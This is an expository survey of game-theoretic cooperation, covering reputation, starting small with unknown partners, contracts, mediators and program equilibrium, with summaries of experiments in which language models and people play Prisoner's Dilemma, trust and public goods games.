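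Two agents may also expect different equilibria. If Row expects full cooperation and Column expects the pattern above, Row will take Column's first defection as a breach and punish it, and Column will take the punishment as a breach too. They end up with mutual defection, even though both are willing to cooperate and each follows a strategy that would work with a partner who expected the same equilibrium.

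### Reputation among changing partners

Tit-for-tat is an example of direct reciprocity, in which an agent rewards or punishes a partner for how that partner treated it. In a large market, two agents may never meet again. Cooperation can then rest on indirect reciprocity, in which an agent that has helped others gets help from third parties. Tewolde and colleagues explain that selfish agents will cooperate this way only if they can see enough of their partners' past behaviour and are likely to play again, even if not with the same partner.

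Whether records sustain cooperation depends on what they contain. First-order information shows only what an agent did. Suppose each agent meets a new partner every round, sees that partner's last move, and copies it. An agent that cooperates gives up 1 point now and receives 2 points from its next partner with probability δ, as with tit-for-tat. At δ = 0.8 the expected return is 1.6 points, so the agent does best to cooperate even with a known defector. If it refused, its next partner could not tell the justified refusal from ordinary cheating. But if every agent reasons this way, nobody punishes defectors, and agents again gain by defecting.

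Higher-order information also shows whom an agent was facing and what those partners had done before. Agents can then excuse a refusal to cooperate with a defector. Such a refusal saves the punisher a point in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the only drawback of punishing was the damage to the punisher's record. Tewolde and colleagues prove that reputation can sustain cooperation in subgame perfect equilibrium when records include higher-order information. For first-order records, they prove this only for the weaker Nash equilibrium.

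Agents that cooperate with everybody are still a problem because they leave punishing defectors to others. Theorists call them second-order free riders. Suppose a share *u* of the population cooperates unconditionally and the rest cooperate only with partners in good standing. Once its record is bad, a constant defector gets 3 points from each unconditional cooperator it meets and 1 from everyone else, an average of 1 + 2*u*. Cooperators get 2, so defectors do better when *u* is more than half. A community can discourage unconditional cooperation by treating cooperation with a known defector as an offence, but its members then need to know about their partners' partners, and sometimes about those agents' partners too.

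Higher-order reputation rules require keeping track of a lot of information, and according to Tewolde and colleagues, first-order rules seem to describe human behaviour better. In their tests, language-model agents cooperated less under reputation than under repetition, and slightly less when reputation records were more detailed.

### GPT-4 and the grudge

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) is the best-known study of how language models play repeated games. It tested GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all of which are now old. The models played ten-round games and were told the number of rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player scored 8 if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 10 and the other player 0.

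One of the opponents was a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, then defected in the rest. It scored 90 points, more than the 72 it would have scored by cooperating throughout, but the pair's combined score was 100 instead of 154. GPT-4 kept defecting in this way when the experimenters changed the labels, the payoffs and the cover story, but it started cooperating again when they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes.

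Constant defection is the equilibrium of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known end, but two other results are evidence that GPT-4 did not defect for that reason. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round, and that it did not respond to changes in the continuation probability (δ), whereas people often cooperate more when further rounds are likely. Tewolde and colleagues also found that δ had no effect on newer models in this game, but they varied it only between 0.7 and 0.9. With their payoffs, cooperation is already risk-dominant at 0.7, so a player who fully understood the game might also have cooperated throughout. Setting δ below 1/2 would be a better test.

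GPT-4 also did badly in the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game in which two players want to make the same choice but prefer different options. People often settle this by taking turns. When its partner alternated, GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option, even though it could correctly predict the partner's next choice from round five. It began alternating when asked to predict the partner's choice before making its own. In games with 195 human participants, the same prompt raised successful coordination in the Battle of the Sexes and slightly raised mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

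### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

In 2025, two studies reported that models trained to reason at length before answering were less cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared pairs of models from four developers in one-shot games. In its public goods game, four players each chose whether to contribute to a pot that the experimenters doubled and divided equally, so each contribution returned half its value to the contributor. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated.

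| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every pair, but the size of the difference varied enormously. Claude hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected even without extended reasoning. In a separate test, making GPT-4o work through the public goods game in fifteen steps cut its cooperation from 96% to 33%. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and the last step in one five-step run was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. A step like that may discourage cooperation more than careful thought does.

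A selfish player does best by defecting in a one-shot dilemma. It would be more worrying if reasoning models also defected when future rounds make cooperation worthwhile. Li and Shirado had groups of four play their public goods game for ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points, and groups of o1 agents averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it, but each additional o1 agent lowered the group's total. Groups with two of each began with 57.5% cooperation and ended below 50%, as GPT-4o became less generous and o1 became somewhat more generous.

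The experimenters told the agents only that future interactions were uncertain, not that they would play repeatedly. This was meant to stop the models from reciting text about repeated games, but it also removed o1's best selfish reason to cooperate. The result is better evidence of how the two kinds of model affect each other than of whether o1 can reason its way to cooperation in a long relationship.

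Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave agents a way to punish free-riders. Seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between two groups. Members of each group could contribute tokens to a common pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and shared among them. In one group, members also received 20 tokens for sanctions, and spending one of these either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away. If everyone joined this group, contributed their first 20 tokens and kept the sanctioning tokens, each would earn 52 tokens a round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

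Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people had in an earlier experiment with a similar design. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.4 and gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its choices. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, mostly gave around half its tokens at its medium reasoning setting and never free-rode. At the high setting it contributed a little more on average but free-rode 30% of the time, although this figure comes from a single run.

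Punishment is itself a dilemma in this game, because the punisher gives up some of its own payoff while the whole group benefits. The cooperative models mostly avoided it. GPT-4o gave rewards and no punishments, whereas people in the earlier experiment had punished more often than they rewarded. Reputation could also have little effect, because the experimenters reshuffled the agents' names every round. The cooperative models therefore seem to have contributed largely because of their own dispositions, and perhaps partly because they could be punished. Such dispositions can sustain cooperation among copies of a generous model, but they would offer little protection against a selfish agent that joined the group.

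### What newer models do

Later results suggest that reasoning itself is not the main cause of defection. In the one-shot dilemmas of Tewolde and colleagues, recent models defected whether or not they reasoned, and only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games. The researchers speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models. Affonso compared two recent models with and without extended thinking in repeated games. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with extended thinking and 28.5% without, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rates differed by half a percentage point. Which company trained a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than whether the model reasoned.

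Many newer models also respond to what their partner does. In Affonso's cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% after its partner defected. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 83.6% and 0.3% of the time, respectively. GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated in either case (2.1% and 1.0%), and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated slightly more after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), so anyone who exploited it would benefit.

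Affonso describes the Claude models as strict reciprocators and the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders, but these figures are a weak basis for the distinction. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both refuse to cooperate straight after a defection. They differ in how they respond once the partner has gone back to cooperating, and a measure based only on the previous round can't isolate that. The labels also fit the figures poorly. GPT-4.1 counts as a reciprocator even though it cooperated after 1.5% of defections, a lower rate than the 2.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, which counts as a grudge-holder.

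Better evidence comes from GPT-5.2, which Tewolde and colleagues list among the models that defect in one-shot dilemmas. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, where each game had an uncertain end, it cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of games. Tit-for-tat best described its play in every condition, although the model punished defections for longer than people did. The two studies used different prompts and payoffs, but a selfish player who understood the value of future rounds would also tend to defect in one-shot games and cooperate in repeated ones.

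Hiding the end of the game seems to matter for other models too. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which models could talk and did not know when play would stop. They cooperated in roughly 89% to 95% of valid responses through round 15. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation, by contrast, fell to zero in a tenth round announced as the last, although the two experiments also differed in whether the players could talk. A marketplace that wants its agents to cooperate should probably not tell them which transaction will be their last.

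### When people play with artificial partners

People may take advantage of an agent that reliably cooperates. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a laboratory experiment. People played one-shot and finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with other people or with an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a human. The kind of partner made no difference in the one-shot games, but in the repeated games people were less likely to cooperate with the artificial agent.

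The experimenters also asked participants what they expected their partner to do. People who expected cooperation were more likely to defect if the partner was artificial, even though a human stood to lose by it. They defected because they were more willing to take a chance to gain, not because they doubted their partner. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) had reported a similar pattern across nine experiments, in which people cooperated less with AI partners although they did not mistrust them.

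Anwar and Georgalos found no such penalty. When people could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, although the gap was no longer statistically significant in the last three of the seven games. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy against a human partner and unconditional cooperation the most common against GPT-5.2, each at 40%. These strategies are hard to tell apart when there are so few defections to respond to.

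Talk may explain the difference, but the experiment can't show this because it had no condition in which two people played without messages. The incentives also differed. The Spanish games had a fixed length, so a player could gain by defecting towards the end. At δ = 0.8, defecting against a tit-for-tat partner loses more than it gains. GPT-5.2 did retaliate, so people may have cooperated with it partly out of self-interest.

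### Should an agent always cooperate?

In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Hintze and Adami (2024) simulated groups of five players representing people. Each player could put 1 unit into a pot, which the game multiplied by *r* and divided equally among the group. A contributor got back *r*/5 of its own unit, so a player lost by contributing unless *r* was at least 5. Over thousands of generations, strategies that earned more became more common. Hintze and Adami then replaced some of each player's four neighbours with AI agents.

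Agents that always contributed made their neighbours richer but no more generous. One more contributor adds *r*/5 to a player's payoff whether or not that player contributes, so the advantage of free-riding stays the same. When each player could set how often the agents around it contributed, the players evolved to make the agents contribute and to keep their own money. Only agents that copied the player changed the players' behaviour. If a share ρ of a player's four neighbours copy it, its decision to contribute brings in 1 + 4ρ units instead of one, and contributing pays when

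*r* ≥ 5/(1 + 4ρ).

With no copying agents, the threshold is 5. It falls to about 1.7 if half the neighbours copy and to 1 if all of them do, at which point the dilemma disappears.

These agents copy the player's current choice perfectly, which real agents could do only if they saw it in advance. Copying the previous choice, as tit-for-tat does, would weaken the effect, because the reward arrives only if there is another round. For a group that stays together at δ = 0.8, the threshold with half the neighbours copying would be about 1.9, still far below 5. Mistakes and poor records would presumably raise it further.

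*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,152 people played with agents that had a selfish, cooperative or fair persona. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as people gave one another, even though they sometimes broke promises they had made before the game. The cooperative agents drew less, which is hard to explain if people only want a reliable partner.

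## Starting small with an unknown partner

Repetition helps an agent whose partner expects to stay, and reputation helps when the partner has a record to check. A new partner may have no record and may be planning to leave. Microcredit lenders face this problem with every new borrower. They typically lend very little at first, then lend more each time the borrower repays. Economists call this approach starting small, or gradualism.

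A small first loan limits what the lender can lose and provides evidence of the borrower's type, the private characteristics that determine how the borrower will behave later. This evidence is weaker if a dishonest borrower would also repay the small loan, since repaying it may be the best way to get a large one.

### A two-round test

*Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) studies a game in which a sender chooses how far to trust a receiver. If the sender trusts at all, the receiver either returns the trust or defaults. The sender's payoff comes first in each cell.

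| | Receiver returns | Receiver defaults |
|---|---|---|
| **No trust** | 24, 15 | 24, 15 |
| **Low trust** | 32, 22 | 20, 42 |
| **Medium trust** | 44, 36 | 12, 72 |
| **High trust** | 56, 42 | 0, 80 |

The game in the paper has no fixed end, but a simplified version with two rounds and no medium trust shows the main trade-off. Suppose the receiver is good with probability *p*, and that a good receiver always returns trust while a bad one always defaults. The sender has three sensible plans.

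Refusing twice earns the sender 48. Testing means choosing low trust first, then high trust if the receiver returned and no trust if it defaulted. This earns 32 + 56 = 88 with a good receiver and 20 + 24 = 44 with a bad one, or 44 + 44*p* on average. Trusting fully means choosing high trust from the start and stopping after a default, which earns 112 with a good receiver and 24 with a bad one, or 24 + 88*p* on average. The sender therefore does best to refuse when *p* is below 1/11, to test when *p* is between 1/11 and 5/11, and to trust fully when *p* is above 5/11.

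If the game offered only high trust or none, the sender would trust when *p* was above 3/11. At *p* = 2/11, the option to test helps both sides, because the sender would otherwise refuse. Testing gives the pair a total of about 110 points, compared with 78 for refusing. At *p* = 4/11, the sender would trust fully if it couldn't test. Testing raises the sender's payoff from 56 to 60 but lowers the pair's total from 147 to about 120. For every *p* between 3/11 and 5/11, the sender gains a little by testing while the receiver loses a lot.

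These totals include what bad receivers gain by defaulting, which a designer might not want to count. Without those gains, the range is narrower, but testing still lowers the combined payoff of senders and good receivers when *p* is between 5/16 and 5/11.

### A partner that waits

A bad receiver that thinks ahead will pass this test. If it defaults on low trust, it gets 42, then 15 when the sender refuses to trust it again, for a total of 57. If it returns low trust, it gets 22, then 80 when it defaults on high trust, for a total of 102. If every receiver passes, the sender gives up payoff to run the test and learns nothing from it. At *p* = 1/4, testing and then trusting fully earns the sender only 46 against such receivers, less than the 48 from refusing.

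A test works only if a bad partner would rather cheat now than wait for the next step, so trust must not rise too much at that step. Medium trust in the full game meets this condition. Receivers in that game care half as much about each round as about the one before. Suppose the sender never trusts again after a default. A receiver that defaults on medium trust gets 72, plus later payoffs worth 15, for a total of 87. If it returns medium trust and defaults on high trust in the next round, it gets only 36 + 40 + 7.5 = 83.5, so it defaults on medium trust. It would not default on low trust if medium trust were sure to follow, because it would get 57 by defaulting at once and 65.5 by waiting one round.

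If a bad receiver were sure of getting medium trust next, it would always wait to default, so in equilibrium the sender randomizes when it raises its trust. In the equilibrium that Kartal and colleagues describe in most detail, one receiver in eight is good and the sender begins with low trust. A bad receiver returns that trust with probability 3/11 and otherwise defaults, so a return raises the sender's estimate that the receiver is good from 12.5% to about 34%. The sender then moves to medium trust with probability 9/43 and otherwise repeats low trust. It reaches high trust only with a good receiver.

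Partners can also fail because they lack the ability to do a job. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, model buyers who place a trial order with a supplier in a developing country to find out whether it can handle a large project. An incompetent supplier can't pass the trial by being patient, so a large jump in order size afterward is less of a problem. But the trial has to resemble the real job, and a very small order may reveal little about whether a supplier can fill a large one.

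### Watson's model

Joel Watson developed a general theory of how fast the stakes should rise. *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) considers two partners who are each unsure of the other's type. Good partners would cooperate indefinitely if each knew the other was good, while bad ones will betray sooner or later. The partners agree on how the stakes will change over time, and each decides at every moment whether to cooperate or betray. *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) states the central result, that cooperation between good partners is viable however pessimistic they initially are about each other.

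The reasoning is easier to follow in a related model from *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022). In each round, a principal chooses the stakes *s*, from 0 to 1, and an agent decides whether to cooperate or betray. If the agent cooperates, both get *s*. If it betrays, the relationship ends, the agent gets *sx* and the principal loses *sc*. Only the agent knows *x*, the number of rounds of cooperation that a betrayal is worth to it.

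At a discount factor of δ = 0.9, cooperating for ever at constant stakes is worth 10 rounds' payoff, so agents with *x* above 10 are bad. Suppose the stakes will rise from *s* to *s*′ in the next round. A bad agent betrays now, instead of waiting one round, if

*sx* ≥ *s* + δ*s*′*x*, which means *s*′/*s* ≤ (1 − 1/*x*)/δ.

For an agent with *x* = 20, the right-hand side is about 1.056, so it will betray now if the stakes are about to rise by less than 5.6% and wait if they are about to rise by more. The threshold is 8.9% for an agent with *x* = 50 and 1.9% for one with *x* = 12. The agents that gain most from betrayal therefore reveal themselves soonest, and those only slightly bad are the hardest to screen out.

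With the same numbers, cooperation can be worthwhile even for a pessimistic principal. Suppose that 99% of agents are bad with *x* = 20, and that a betrayal costs the principal five times the current stakes, *s*. If all the bad agents betrayed in the first round, no starting level would make the relationship worthwhile. But if the stakes rise by exactly 5.6% a round, bad agents do not care when they betray, so they may spread their betrayals out. If a tenth of the remaining agents betray in each round, the principal expects to gain 0.9*s* − 0.1 × 5*s* = 0.4*s* every round. After about 44 rounds, only good agents are left. The stakes have grown about elevenfold by then, so they must begin at about 9% of the maximum. If 99.9% of agents were bad, the process would take about 66 rounds and the stakes would have to begin at about 3% of the maximum.

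However, a viable relationship may still be worth little to the principal. In the example with 99% bad agents, the principal's expected gain from the whole relationship is only about a quarter of what one round of cooperation at full stakes would bring. A principal with any other use for its time would probably choose that instead.

Raising the stakes slowly also tempts the partners to abandon the schedule. If all the bad agents have left, the remaining partners have no reason to keep the stakes low, and both would gain by jumping to the maximum. But if bad agents foresee the jump, they will wait for it. The best equilibria in *Starting Small and Commitment* separate good from bad partners quickly, and Watson contrasts this with what happens when the schedule must survive renegotiation. Hua and Watson let the principal revise its plan as it learns about the agent. In equilibrium, the stakes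 still start small and rise gradually to the maximum, whatever the mix of types. Making enforced commitments step by step is another way to stop the parties from rewriting the schedule.

### Partners who can leave and start again

Starting small can also deter cheating in markets without records. Hua and Watson describe a model by Ghosh and Ray (1996) in which players can leave a partner at any time and find a new one who knows nothing of their past. Some players care only about the present, so everyone begins new relationships at a lower level of cooperation to weed them out. The low start also discourages players who care about the future from cheating, because they would have to start again at that level with a new partner.

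The standard Prisoner's Dilemma can show how long such a trial period needs to be. If the stakes scale each payoff's distance from the 1 point that mutual defection brings, then at 30% stakes mutual cooperation earns each player 1.3 points and a lone defector gets 1.6. At full stakes, a player who cheats and then finds a new partner gains 1 point. If every relationship begins with two rounds at 30% stakes and δ is 0.8, the cheater expects to lose 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.64), or about 1.01 points, during the new trial period, which is slightly more than the gain from cheating. One trial round would not be enough even at zero stakes, because the cheater would expect to lose at most 0.8 points.

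Honest players must also repeat the trial period whenever a relationship ends for an innocent reason. But the arrangement needs no shared record of past conduct, so it might suit software agents that can easily change their names.

### People who chose their own stakes

Experiments at the University of Wisconsin tested starting small in relationships of only two rounds. In *Building rational cooperation on their own* (2019), James Andreoni, Michael Kuhn and Larry Samuelson had people play two Prisoner's Dilemmas with the same partner and divide 10 units of stakes between the two games. In a game with stakes of *x*, each player got 3*x* tokens if both cooperated and *x* if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4*x* and the other player got nothing.

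Selfish players should defect in both games, because each knows that the second is the last. The theory behind the experiment assumes that some people prefer to cooperate if their partner is likely enough to do the same. People differ in how likely that must be, and some will never cooperate. Others who would defect in a single game may cooperate in the first of two, to make their partner more willing to cooperate in the second.

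A smaller first game makes cooperation less risky and leaves more to gain in the second. But *Starting Small*, a 2016 version of the paper, explains that a first game with almost nothing at stake becomes cheap talk. A player who plans to defect in the second game gives up the first game's stakes by cooperating, and gets three times the second game's stakes if this persuades the partner to cooperate. With stakes of 5 and 5, pretending is worthwhile only if it raises the chance that the partner cooperates later by more than 33 percentage points. The required increase is 22 points with stakes of 4 and 6 and less than 4 points with stakes of 1 and 9, so cooperation in a tiny first game is weak evidence about a partner.

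In the main sessions, 44 people played 20 of these two-game relationships, each with a new partner. Both partners proposed a division of the stakes, and the computer picked one proposal at random without revealing whose it was. Andreoni and colleagues compared the results with an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Samuelson, in which 110 people played under randomly chosen divisions. In both groups, joint payoffs were highest with stakes of 4 in the first game and 6 in the second. A curve fitted to the results put the best share for the second game at about 64% when divisions were random and 66% when players proposed them.

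Most people started large at first, but more of them started small as they played more relationships. In the first six relationships, an average of 61% started large, proposing higher stakes for the first game than for the second, and 36% started small, proposing the reverse. In the last six, 36% started large and 54% started small. In a separate session of 40 relationships with 22 people, the share starting small rose from 45% to 64%.

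Over the last ten relationships, pairs earned about 10% more when players chose the division than when the computer did. Part of the gap arose because some random divisions were very bad. But when the second game held 40%, 50% or 60% of the stakes, pairs still earned about 19% more if a player had chosen the division. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that a balanced proposal signals a willingness to cooperate. In the later relationships, people who had proposed a balanced division were more likely to cooperate when they saw a different balanced one in use, which must have come from their partner. This difference did not appear over all 20 relationships, and people who propose balanced divisions may simply be more cooperative, so the evidence for signalling is suggestive at best.

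Starting small made cooperation more rewarding in these short relationships but did not make it the norm. The gains were also small compared with what full cooperation would have brought. A pair that always cooperated would have earned 60 tokens, and a pair that always defected would have earned 20. In the last ten relationships, pairs averaged 24.4 tokens under random divisions and 26.9 under chosen ones, or about 11% and 17% of the possible gain.

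Starting large may even be better when the relationship has a fixed end. Kartal and colleagues note that as a known end approaches, the future of a relationship is worth less each round, which weakens the case for raising the stakes. They cite an experiment by Brown and colleagues (2004) in which employers and workers played finitely repeated games, and successful relationships had high wages and high effort from the beginning.

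### Raising the stakes in groups

Starting small can also help when nobody wants to cheat. In the two-player stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2, a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose stag or hare expects to earn half a point less from stag than from hare. Cutting all the payoffs to a tenth still leaves hare with the higher expected payoff, but it reduces the expected loss from choosing stag to 0.05 points.

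A hunter might accept this loss to show the other that it is willing to hunt stag. Suppose one round at full stakes follows, in which both would hunt hare without the gesture. If both hunt stag instead, each gains 2 more points. A gesture at full stakes is worthwhile if it makes this switch at least 25 percentage points more likely. At a tenth of the stakes, an increase of 2.5 percentage points is enough. But the other hunter may be less impressed by a gesture that risks less, so the best starting level again depends on how much a small success changes expectations.

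Maoliang Ye and colleagues tested this idea in 2020 with a weakest-link game, in which a group's result depends on its least cooperative member. The four-player stag hunt is one such game, since a single hare hunter can spoil the hunt. The experimenters set the sequence of stakes and varied it between groups, so the players' own caution could not determine which groups started small. Hua and Watson report that cooperation was associated with stakes that began low and rose gradually.

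Andreoni and colleagues cite other experiments with similar results. In two from 2016, by Kamijo, Ozono and Shimizu, rising stakes helped people cooperate in coordination games and public goods games. In 2006, Roberto Weber found that groups coordinate better if they begin small and add members slowly. In a weakest-link game, each new member might spoil the result, so growing slowly limits how much doubt the group has to overcome at once.

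### When starting small hurts

Kartal and colleagues tested gradualism in a game where, unlike in Ye's experiment, players could gain by cheating. They used the game in the table of trust levels and recruited 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz. Half played with all four trust levels and half with only high trust or none. Each relationship continued to another round with probability 3/4, and receivers' payoffs fell by a third each round to make receivers less patient.

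One in eight receivers was a computer that always returned trust, and the senders knew this. The rest were people, except in the harshest setting, where three more in every eight were computers that always defaulted. The experimenters also varied the sender's payoffs. Full trust is worthwhile in the all-or-nothing game only if enough of the human receivers are trustworthy, and the share needed ranged from 4% to 42%. The last two columns below show how much of the possible joint gain from cooperation the players achieved, where 0% means they earned only what they would have without any trust.

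| Setting | Trustworthy people needed | All trust levels | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4% | 33% | 46% |
| Larger losses from default | 15% | 27% | 31% |
| Smaller gains from trust | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| Smaller gains, plus three computers that always default | 42% | 13% | 1% |

Only the differences in the first and last rows are statistically significant. The option to start small lowered joint payoffs where full trust was a fairly good bet, and raised them only where senders had strong reasons to expect a default.

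The senders' choices explain much of this. When all trust levels were available, between 54% and 69% of senders started with low trust, depending on the setting. In the all-or-nothing version of the baseline setting, about two thirds chose high trust from the start and kept to it at least until a default. In the all-or-nothing version of the harshest setting, 61% did not trust at all in the first two rounds. Most senders started small when they could, even in the baseline setting, where most would otherwise have trusted fully.

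Most of the loss from caution in the baseline fell on receivers. They achieved 77% of their possible gain from full cooperation with all trust levels available and 106% without the intermediate ones. The figure can exceed 100% because receivers gain so much by defaulting on high trust. Senders achieved 8% and 12%, which is not a significant difference. Someone who gives no weight to defaulters' gains would therefore find the loss less worrying than someone looking only at the joint figures would. In the harshest setting, small steps mainly protected senders from losses. With the intermediate levels, senders' payoffs were about the same as if they had never trusted anyone, and without those levels they were clearly worse.

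Receivers tended to return high trust more often in the all-or-nothing game than in the game with more levels, even though in theory extra options should never hurt senders, who can ignore them. Kartal and colleagues suggest that frequent testing may show receivers that senders expect them to default, which weakens their wish to be fair. Receivers may also have understood the rewards for defaulting better in the game with more levels. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but either would make testing less useful than a model with fixed types implies.

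When all the levels were available, individual senders still earned more from the gradual strategies predicted by the theory than from the other common strategies. An agent may therefore want to begin with small deals even where the market as a whole would do better offering only full-sized ones.

### Language-model agents

No one appears to have directly tested starting small with language-model agents. Such a test would raise the stakes between the same agents as they cooperated, and compare the result with relationships that began at full stakes. The experiments described in earlier sections did not do this. Madmoun and Lahlou's curriculum moved agents through a series of different games, but the agents' cooperation did not determine the stakes of the next game.

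Studies have found opposite effects from changing the size of the stakes alone. In a 2025 study, language models cooperated in investment games mainly when the stakes were low, while a 2026 study found that higher stakes raised cooperation. Such findings can differ because "higher stakes" can mean different things. Multiplying every payoff by ten should not change what a selfish player does in a single round, but raising the return on cooperation can, as in Madmoun and Lahlou's "high-stakes" public goods game, where the higher return removed the reason to free-ride.

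Neither result settles whether starting small would work. If agents cooperate at low stakes and defect at high ones, small deals will go well but provide little evidence about large ones. If they cooperate more at high stakes, a cautious start could make a good partner look worse than it is. Starting small is useful only to the extent that an agent's behaviour at low stakes predicts what the same agent will do later, which cannot be determined from average cooperation rates at each level.

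Affonso's repeated games offer a more useful hint. Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in the announced last round, much like a calculating receiver that returns trust until defaulting earns more. Small early deals would not have screened it out. Claude Opus 4.6 often kept cooperating to the end, so the two models could look similar in early rounds and behave very differently in the last. The stakes in these games did not rise, so it is unknown how either model would respond to a larger final prize.

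The human experiments therefore give designers hypotheses to test, but their settings may not carry over to AI agents. The best division in the Wisconsin experiment, with a little over a third of the stakes in the first game, depended on how many of the participants were willing to cooperate and how readily others imitated them. Both could be different among language-model agents, and could change whenever a developer releases a new model.

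## Contracts, mediators and readable programs

Starting small limits what an untested partner can take, but players who can bind themselves before they choose may not need to test each other first. One player's unconditional promise to cooperate, even if binding, does not lead to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes. The other player still gains by defecting, so the commitment has to depend on what that player does. Players can arrange this with a contract, a mediator or programs that read one another's code.

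### Paying each other to cooperate

A contract is an enforced agreement that moves payoffs between players according to what they do. Suppose Row and Column sign a contract in which each pays the other 1.5 points for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out. If only Row cooperates, Row's payoff rises from 0 to 1.5 and Column's falls from 3 to 1.5.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
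|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Each player now earns half a point more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the other does, so cooperation is dominant. The payoffs are the same as when a lone defector pays its partner a 1.5-point fine. Any payment above 1 point would work, because without the payment a player loses 1 point by cooperating.

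If the contract takes effect only when both players sign, signing is safe, because if either refuses, they play the original game. But the two must still agree on terms. If Column paid 1.9 points for Row's cooperation and Row paid 1.1 for Column's, cooperation would still be dominant, but Row would end up with 2.8 points and Column with 1.2. Column would still do better than the 1 point it gets without a contract, so a tough bargainer can take most of the gain. The players can't avoid bargaining by making separate offers, since Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie have shown that side payments can backfire when each player chooses its own.

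An enforcer must also observe the moves and collect the payments. Suppose it detects a defection with probability *d* and otherwise treats the defector as a cooperator. Defecting saves a player 1 point but loses it an expected 1.5*d* points in payments, so cooperation is dominant only if *d* is above two thirds. Raising the payment to 3 points lowers this threshold to one third, but it also makes deceiving the enforcer more profitable. If both players cooperate and Column convinces the enforcer that Row defected, Column ends up with 3.5 points and Row with 0.5 under the smaller payment, compared with 5 and −1 under the larger one.

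### Handing over the move

A mediator is a third party that follows a public rule to move for any player who delegates to it. *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (2009), by Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz, studies mediators that cannot force players to delegate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a suitable rule is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. The table shows Row's payoffs.

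| | Column delegates | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Row cooperates** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Row defects** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse for Row than defecting, and it is better if Column delegates too, so it weakly dominates defection. Mutual defection without the mediator is still an equilibrium, because a player who delegates alone gets 1 point, the same as from defecting. This equilibrium is fragile, though, because any chance that Column will delegate makes delegating the better choice for Row. In the stag hunt, Row needed to be at least two thirds sure that Column would cooperate.

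The mediator doesn't have to collect fines or watch players who act for themselves. It only needs to know who has delegated and be able to make their moves. But a dishonest mediator can do a lot of damage, for example by taking a bribe from Column to cooperate for Row and defect for Column. Suppose Column delegates, and Row thinks the mediator will follow its rule with probability *m* and otherwise betray Row this way. Delegating is then worth 2*m* points to Row, which beats the 1 point from defecting only when *m* is above one half. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites a similar problem in auctions, where many standard designs are unworkable unless the auctioneer is also bound not to exploit what it learns from the bids.

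### Programs that read one another

Tennenholtz's earlier *Program Equilibrium* (2004) does without the third party. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code before choosing a move. One such program cooperates if the other's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. Submitting this program is therefore an equilibrium for both players, and it produces cooperation even in a game played only once.

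But an extra space in one of the programs makes both defect. Two companies that independently wrote programs on this principle would get 1 point each, even though both wanted to cooperate. They would have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

Programs can avoid this by responding to what the other program does instead of how its code is written. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses one such program, DupocBot, which comes from earlier work by Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022). Its name is short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all mathematical proofs up to a certain length and cooperates only if one shows that the other program will cooperate with it. No program can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

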